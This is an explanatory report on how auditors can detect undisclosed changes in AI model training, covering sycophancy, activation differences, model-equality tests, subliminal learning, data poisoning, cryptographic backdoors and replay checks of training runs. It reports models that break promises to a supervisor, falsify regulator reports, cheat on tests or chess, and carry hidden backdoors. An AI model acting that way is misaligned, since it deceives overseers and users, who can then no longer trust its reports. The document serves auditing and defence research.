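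OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to publish known limitations with each update. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

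OpenAI made this error even though it had the old version, the new version and the details of the training, and wasn't trying to deceive its own testers. It had no measurement of the property that had changed. An outside auditor could probably have found the fault by putting the same questions to both versions and scoring the answers for flattery, but only if sycophancy was among the properties the auditor tested.

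### Differences in internal activity

An auditor with the weights of both versions may not need such a list. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces in a model's internal activity even when the model is reading something unrelated.

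The researchers gave 10,000 samples of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activity h at a layer in the middle of the model and, for each of the first five tokens, calculated the average difference between the two versions:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves mostly what fine-tuning has added to the model's activity on every text.

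To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into the model and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activity while it answered ordinary questions, to see how the answers changed. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. Its predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a cat coffee.

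They then tested whether an AI agent running on GPT-5 could use this evidence to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. Most of the models had learned false facts, and others had learned to give harmful advice or play a game with a secret word. Another AI model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of models with an average grade of at least 2, which requires roughly the right topic, and the share with an average of at least 4, which requires specific details.

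| Evidence available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from both versions to 50 prompts of its choice | 39% | 1% |
| Differences in internal activity, with no prompts of its choice | 82% | 24% |
| Differences in internal activity, with 5 prompts of its choice | 91% | 30% |

All the agents also received answers to 20 standard prompts. The agent without the internal differences could question both the old and the new version, so the table shows how well agents can compare versions by their internal activity and by their answers. Internal activity revealed much more. Even the best agent, however, usually identified the topic but not the details.

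The comparison can also use a version older than the one immediately before fine-tuning. For ten of the models with false facts, Minder and colleagues used the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the two versions now included all of the developer's ordinary post-training.

### Traces of unusually narrow training

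These traces may be a product of artificial training data. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can reduce its loss by shifting towards baking whatever the input. A developer's normal post-training covers many subjects, so such a shift would not reduce the loss. A tool that finds the planted behaviours in AuditBench may likewise do worse on a commercial model.

Minder and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it. They first checked whether the shift helped the model with its training data, by replacing the part of the new model's activity that lay along δ with the old model's activity:

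h_replaced = P · h_old + (I − P) · h_new

Here P keeps only the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. The replacement increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, it reduced the loss in two of the three, so fine-tuning had made those two slightly worse on such text, which is a sign of overfitting. The result for the third model, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing its activity in almost any direction did some harm.

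The researchers also mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Even a modest amount greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which partly explains its weaker trace. The mixture impaired learning much less in the other two models.

The traces were fainter after more realistic training. They were still partly readable in models fine-tuned for a professional domain, but broad training for conversation left few or none. A trace is therefore good evidence of a change, but an auditor can't conclude from a missing trace that nobody fine-tuned the model. The method would probably have been of little use for detecting the GPT-4o update, which changed the reward signals in a broad round of post-training.

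### Is this still the same model?

Most customers have only black-box access to a model through the provider's interface, and the provider may change the model without announcing it. Customers who have the weights of both versions could compare hashes of the files, but those without the weights need a statistical test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the approach on which most later work builds. The auditor collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from a trusted reference, such as published weights or the same interface at an earlier date. The auditor then collects answers to the same prompts from the current interface and calculates

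D = s(old, old) + s(new, new) − 2 · s(old, new)

where s is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions at which they have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, D is zero apart from chance variation.

Suppose the old model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the new model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the new model match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the old model matches one from the new model with the same probability, so D = 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. To judge whether chance could explain this value, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D is at least as large.

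With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had stored the weights less precisely or added a hidden watermark to the output. It also detected fine-tuning on a subject the prompts did not cover. After one pass through a small set of programming examples, a Llama model continued Wikipedia text differently enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's published weights.

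Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Some interfaces return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities over time. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The paper estimates that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the interfaces the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

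Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log probabilities by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the likeliest reply. If a model's internal score for one token is higher than for the other by d, it chooses that token with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a perfect tie, p is 50%. If a small change to the weights raises d to 0.01, p rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn a mixture of two replies into the same reply every time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only text.

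### What a positive result means

A positive result means that the interface's answers no longer come from the same distribution as the reference answers, but it doesn't show what changed or why. The provider may have retrained the model, or it may instead have edited the system prompt, compressed the weights, changed the temperature, moved to different chips or introduced a software bug.

The 2025 log-probability study illustrates how little an outsider can establish about a suspected change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces for up to about four months and identified 37 suspected changes. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. When the researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, none explained what had happened.

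Even honest providers of the same model give somewhat different answers, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, and usually don't document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined how much these choices weaken the 2024 test and a successor from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which had reported greater power than earlier methods. After the researchers adjusted both tests to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, neither could detect, from 200 requests, a provider that secretly answered 10% of them with another model.

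Their own test first estimates a single temperature that accounts for shifts across the whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give even at that temperature. It wrongly flagged honest interfaces in at most 6.9% of trials. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the 10% substitution.

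It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Under ordinary user settings, it detected this substitution 69% of the time when the old release came from one provider, and never when it came from the developer's own platform. Retraining often produces a model similar to the original, so this result matters more for detecting undisclosed changes than the successes with unrelated models.

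*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also tries to distinguish a change of model from a change of settings. Its test flagged a replaced model in 78% of trials and a slight change in sampling temperature in 8%. But it also flagged the same model in 61% of trials when the amount of reasoning before each answer was raised from minimal to high. A customer might then wrongly accuse the provider of switching models.

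A negative result means only that the test found no difference in the answers it sampled. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the 2024 test to examine companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that passing does not certify that a company serves the right model.

These tests are suited to checking a provider's promise to keep a model the same. They are much less useful when a developer releases a new version, because everyone already knows it differs from the old one. The auditor then wants to know whether it differs in a way the developer did not declare or intend.

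### Checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one such difference. It examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that aims to do what its developers want and a model that aims only for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

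The researchers therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure of reward-seeking was the difference

R(grader wants A, other party wants B) − R(grader wants B, other party wants A)

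where R is how often the model uses style A. A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader. The other party was necessary because, in early experiments with only one, the models assumed that everyone else shared its preference.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was designed to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The copies covered three aspects of programming style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

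Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' behavior changed much less in conflicts between the other parties, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

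| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late one by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

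An auditor who tested only the late checkpoint, and only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. The early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time under the same conditions, so the late checkpoint would have looked like an improvement.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained one of these models to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training. The method also mostly identified whom a model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

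The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and other runs may differ. Fine-tuning on the documents also changes the model, possibly in unintended ways. Both versions of the honesty documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model might only mean the method did not work on it.

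### Choosing the reference and the measure

All these comparisons depend on an earlier version that the auditor can trust. If the old version already has the hidden behaviour, comparing it with the new one won't reveal that behaviour, just as a reference print with a fault won't reveal the same fault in a later print. For a model with published weights, an auditor can keep a copy and its hash. For a closed model, the auditor may have only a record of past answers or the checkpoints the developer chooses to supply, and a developer hiding a change could supply checkpoints from after it.

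The auditor also needs either a specific hypothesis or a general measure sensitive enough to detect changes that nobody has thought of. Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to test a specific hypothesis, which OpenAI had not done for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. General measures require no such guess, but log probabilities don't show what kind of change occurred, and differences in internal activity are easiest to interpret after unusually narrow training.

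The two approaches work best in sequence. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their inexpensive test often and investigating further when it raises an alarm. An auditor with access to the weights could then use differences in internal activity to form a hypothesis and test it on both versions. This can establish how the new model behaves differently, but the auditor would still need evidence about the training run to decide whether the developer's declared changes were enough to cause the difference.

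## Why a model's behaviour may not reveal its training

An auditor with weak tools or too little time misses some faults that better methods would catch. Other limits would remain even for a very capable auditor. Computer scientists have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, and quite different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Access to the training data also helps less than one might expect, because the data can change a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the data.

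### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company may have built in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as adjusting the last digits of the loan amount.

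To define "undetectable", the researchers compare two training procedures. The ordinary one produces a clean model, h. The dishonest one produces a backdoored model, h′, along with the key. A test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it flags the model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. Both words have exact meanings, which depend on a number n that works like the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. For example, 2^−n is negligible but 1/n² is not. Doubling n from 100 to 200 divides 2^−n by about 10^30, but divides 1/n² only by four.

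Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If a backdoor is undetectable, the test also flags almost 5% of backdoored models, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a flag. Undetectability has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which the test has access to the weights.

The main theorem is that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every procedure that trains a classifier, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor who could reliably detect such a backdoor from the model's answers would have broken the cryptography behind it. Someone without the key also can't produce a new backdoored input, even after seeing many of them.

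Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box version only for two simple types of neural network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights keep their random initial values throughout training. The proofs also need more specific assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. Under those assumptions, an auditor with the weights and all the training data still can't detect the backdoor. The dishonest trainer uses the declared algorithm and data, and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. Replaying the training run would therefore reveal nothing unless the auditor had supplied those numbers or had some proof that they were random.

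### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one into a commercial model. It covers models that output a class or a single number, whereas a chatbot writes long answers. The white-box version does not extend to large language models, whose weights all change over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. They also say that someone who examined the weights might recognise their more general, black-box backdoor. Access to a language model's weights may therefore still be useful.

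The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training procedure. A dishonest developer does, and a senior employee might, but an outsider who poisons the training data by slipping in examples chosen to change the model's behaviour does not. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this outsider cannot get the same protection if the backdoor enters the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples.

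The proof relies on the defender being able to repeat the attacker's training. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train a model that recognises it too. An attacker can't use this training to install a trigger that is too complicated to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

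However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Investigators might have some after an incident, but an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything would have none. Kaneko's proof is about identifying the trigger, which is a separate problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor might still try to remove it, for instance by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can fail, because a developer can prepare any neural network so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged. An auditor who tried it would probably notice that nothing had changed, which would be suspicious.

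Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, likened a better approach to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that removal without detection can work for some models. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at a maximum as a clock does, and gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs.

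To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y, but the program never receives x and y together. All three calculations are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right more than 99% of the time. The user does not need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

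The method needs only black-box access to the model, but the user must know that the correct answers come close to following a certain type of mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. An addition question can be split into several random ones, but nobody knows how to do the same for a request to summarise a contract. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Even if it did, the user would get a safer model but would not learn whether the developer had put a backdoor in the original.

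### Different objectives that fit the same behaviour

An auditor may be unable to tell what a model's training rewarded even when the model behaves openly and consistently.

Suppose that a travel assistant recommends the cheapest hotel in each of 1,000 test cities. Its objective may be to save customers money. But if a company called Northgate owns the cheapest hotel in all of these cities, and no other hotel there, an objective of promoting Northgate fits the results equally well. An auditor could write the assistant's objective as

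score = a · C + b · N

where C is 1 for the cheapest hotel and 0 for the others, and N is 1 for a Northgate hotel and 0 for the others. In every test city, one hotel scores a + b and the rest score 0. The assistant makes the same recommendations whenever a + b is positive. With a = 1 and b = 0 it cares only about price, with a = 0 and b = 1 it cares only about Northgate, and with a = 2 and b = −1 it even has a mild dislike of Northgate.

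Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. Testing another thousand cities where Northgate owns the cheapest hotel would not solve it. The auditor needs a city where a different company owns the cheapest hotel, because the assistant's choice there depends on whether a is greater than b. Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by giving a model documents in which its grader and another party wanted opposite things. But an auditor has to think of Northgate before looking for such a city. If the developer had declared a reward for low prices but not a second reward for Northgate bookings, all 1,000 tests would have supported the declaration.

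### Estimating a range of objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to make this ambiguity visible by estimating a range of objectives instead of a single one. They took language models before and after reinforcement learning that made them less toxic, and collected an answer from each version to the same prompts. They assumed that the objective R is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that it favours the trained model's answer with probability

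p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

Here R₁ is the score of the trained model's answer, R₂ is the score of the original model's answer, and α is a constant. The method starts with a wide range of possible weights and gradually favours those that fit the pairs of answers.

For the travel assistant, an exact calculation of this type would soon establish that a + b is positive, but would leave a − b as uncertain as before. The auditor could then see which cities to test next. Bou and colleagues simplified the calculation by treating the uncertainties about the weights as independent. When only the sum of two weights affects the results, this can make both weights look well known, so the estimated range may be much too narrow.

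The method did give useful results on toxicity. The estimated objective agreed with about 75% of the answer pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and 77% for one with 8 billion. When Bou and colleagues trained the smaller model on the estimate from the first of five batches of data, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments of text. Training on estimates from later batches reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward, without this side effect. An objective can therefore fit the observed answers fairly well and still lead to very different behaviour when someone trains a model on it.

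The range of estimates also helped identify answers to prompts in which the researchers had planted irrelevant keywords. The plausible objectives differed more on an affected answer than on an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, while an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance at separating the two.

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an auditor would not know the true reward and so could not check estimates against it. The auditor would also need the model from before the reinforcement learning. More data narrow the range of estimates even if the true objective lies outside it, for example because the chosen features don't capture that objective. A narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the developer used no other reward.

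### A trait passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning makes reading the training data a less reliable way for an auditor to avoid these problems. In this effect, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model acquires a trait from another through data that appear unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. In the original experiments, it removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model that never receives the instruction, on the remaining lists.

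When Nief and colleagues did this with wolves, the student's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. The training data consisted of 10,000 lists of numbers and contained no text about animals.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers tested that student without its training system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%. They also found no effect when they trained all the student's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo later observed it in a small model when they trained all the weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

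### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models with the same starting weights, and not between different base models. A simplified version of their theoretical account suggests why. Suppose that the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix showing how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

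Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. If the student started from unrelated weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

Tang and colleagues tested this condition on families of small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in different orders, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase in that group was 61 points. Shared starting weights therefore make the effect much stronger and more reliable, but they are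 not necessary.

This condition is easy to meet, since a developer may well use one version of a model to write training data for another built on the same base. The trait can also be harmful. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

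### What an auditor could miss in the data

A person who read the wolf data would see only lists of numbers. A statistical check might do better. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, students from the Pythia family of models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, while those from the OLMo family showed only 5% to 36%. An auditor could look for unusual frequencies, but would need to know what frequencies to expect. The order of the numbers seems to matter too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect in earlier work.

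Even a perfect statistical check of the data could fail. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used uniformly random numbers with no teacher model, and changed the model's stated favourite animal by having the training code ignore some of the numbers. An auditor could not have detected the preference from the numbers alone and would have needed the code as well.

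Records of where the data came from would also help. If a developer discloses that another model wrote part of the data, the auditor can examine that model for traits the new one may have acquired. The records may have to go back several generations, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that a trait faded slowly as each student model taught the next. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the change in a student's weights, without the training data. Like the comparisons of model versions, this method requires a trusted copy of the model from before that training.

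### A few hundred documents among millions

Sometimes the evidence in the data is plain but extremely rare. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an outsider would need only a small number of documents to create a simple backdoor, which made a model write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. For the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

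About 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model's data, those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

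Random sampling would be a poor way to find the 250 documents. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read roughly 720,000 to have a 50% chance.

However, an automated filter could probably catch documents full of gibberish. A subtler behaviour might need documents that look more ordinary, and these pretraining experiments do not show that 250 of those would be enough. Souly and colleagues also found that 100 documents did not work, and they did not test models close to the size of the leading commercial ones. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A developer's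 later training might therefore remove such a backdoor by accident, but an auditor could not assume that it had.

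## Checking the training run itself

If an auditor can't tell from a finished model how the developer trained it, they can ask for records of the training run. The developer usually writes those records, so the auditor needs a way to check whether they are accurate.

### What a file hash identifies

A matching hash confirms that a customer has the weights the developer published. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), the hash does not show how those weights were produced. A developer who trained on an undeclared data source can still publish a valid hash of the result.

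Reproducible builds let anyone check ordinary software for tampering. In a reproducible build, the same source code and build tools always produce the same program, bit for bit, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. A mismatch suggests tampering. This check rarely works for AI models because, even without tampering, two runs of the same training procedure usually end with different weights.

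One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary with the chip, the software and the timing. Each small difference affects the next update, and the differences compound over millions of updates.

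Software can control the order or record how the original run rounded its results, but this takes substantial computing resources. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a method that records rounding decisions needed 4.75 times as much extra computation and over 1,100 times as much storage as their own method, which tolerates small differences.

Another option is to have someone other than the developer run the training and sign the record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this. It hashes the data, starting model, settings and results. It reliably detected later changes to any of these files and barely slowed the training. However, developers have to use approved training procedures instead of their own code, and these procedures so far cover only simple classification and regression models. The auditor also has to trust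 the platform, because an intruder who controlled it could sign a false record.

### How replay works

Replay avoids most of the rounding problem by checking short stretches of a run, in which small differences have little time to grow.

The developer first declares the starting weights, the data and their order, the code, the settings, and the seeds for any random numbers. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint includes the optimiser state, a summary of past gradients that many training methods use to choose the next step. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints.

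The developer then commits to the checkpoints by publishing one hash that depends on all of them, so changing any checkpoint later would produce a different hash. The developer usually calculates this hash with a Merkle tree, hashing each checkpoint and then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With 1,024 checkpoints, the developer needs only ten other hashes to prove that a particular checkpoint was in the committed set.

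Only then does a random draw select the segments to check. If the developer knew the selection earlier, it could take care to run only those segments as declared. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, re-runs the declared steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the difference as

e = ‖w_replay − w_end‖ / ‖w_replay − w_start‖

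Here w_start and w_end are the weights in the two checkpoints, and w_replay is the weights the verifier gets by replaying the segment. The numerator is the distance between the replayed and recorded results, and the denominator is how far the weights moved in the replay. The error e is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the recorded weights never moved. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance, which it sets by replaying segments it knows were recorded honestly.

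Each segment must also start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last must end with the released model. A hash of the released weights ties the model to the run. Otherwise, a developer could present the record of one run and release the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to a future version of their system.

### Where the method came from

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced replay so that people could prove they had done the computation needed to train a model. The paper defines a dishonest record as one that takes less computation to produce than the genuine one. An undisclosed change may not save any computation, so an auditor needs a broader test. Researchers later found that an adversary could construct records that passed the 2021 check while using less computation than honest training requires.

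In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address how to check which data a developer used. They treat replay as the definitive test of a suspicious segment, but a verifier can replay only a small share of segments, so they add tests that need less computation and can be run on every segment. One looks for unusual jumps in the loss. Another uses the fact that models tend to memorise recent training data temporarily, so a model should do unusually well on the data that the developer says it has just seen.

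How long replay takes depends mostly on how much of the run the verifier repeats. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking an honest record took 6.1% of the original training time.

### How many segments to check

If someone altered a fraction f of the segments, each random draw misses the altered ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that k draws select at least one is therefore

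1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments altered | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

An undeclared data source mixed in throughout the run would affect almost every segment, so the verifier would need to replay only a few to select an affected one. A brief change is much harder to find. If it affected only one of the run's 10,000 segments, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of selecting it.

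Nguyen and colleagues tested this calculation on three types of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, checking ten segments of each run. If the trainer fabricated 10% of the record, the formula gives a 35% chance that all ten checks will miss the fabricated part. In the tests, the system accepted 31% to 47% of these runs, depending on the type of network. It accepted 2% to 4% of runs that were 30% fabricated, and none that were half fabricated. It also rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the training labels or tampered with the gradients at every step, because those changes affected every segment.

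For a change confined to one segment, the chance of selecting it was only 1.5% to 12%, even in these short runs.

Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full SciCheck procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time went to a second check, in which the verifier trains its own model and compares that model's gradient statistics with the submitted ones. This check was little better than guessing at telling fabricated records from genuine ones, so most of the procedure's ability to detect fabrication came from replay.

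### Recognising an altered segment

Selecting an altered segment helps only if the replay differs from the record by more than the tolerance. If that happens for a share r of altered segments, the chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − fr)^k

If 1% of segments are altered (f = 1%) and 300 segments are checked, the chance of detecting the tampering is 95% when replay detects every altered segment checked. If replay detects only one in ten of them, the chance falls to 26%.

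Nguyen and colleagues reported one such failure. A check selected a segment in which the trainer had computed only the first 35 of 50 steps. The segment passed because the difference e was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance had to be loose because the network was an image classifier whose calculations did not repeat exactly on the GPU. Even so, the full system wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of this type of network, but no honest runs of the other two types.

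Su and colleagues developed OVIG for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights, and it uses the whole distribution of differences because a single overall distance can hide a change that affects only a few weights. The researchers set the limits by running honest training on ten GPU models from Nvidia and AMD.

They then tried skipping part of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with lower precision and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every altered segment that it replayed. In a harder test, the company secretly nudged the model towards particular wrong answers while trying to stay within the verifier's limits. This changed 86% of the targeted predictions in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights when there was no verification, and none under OVIG's limits.

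The researchers also tried limiting the distance between weights, as in the 2021 method. This worked on the Qwen3 model when each segment was a single step, but with segments of 2,000 steps, the manipulation changed every targeted prediction. Longer segments save storage, but under a distance limit they leave more room for a harmful change.

Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably have missed the manipulation. In an image classifier, the manipulation changed all ten targeted answers but lowered overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

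In an example with a million training steps, OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation when a five-member committee replayed 5% of the run. The example involved training only about 25 million of the model's weights, so the added computation for checking a full training run could be quite different.

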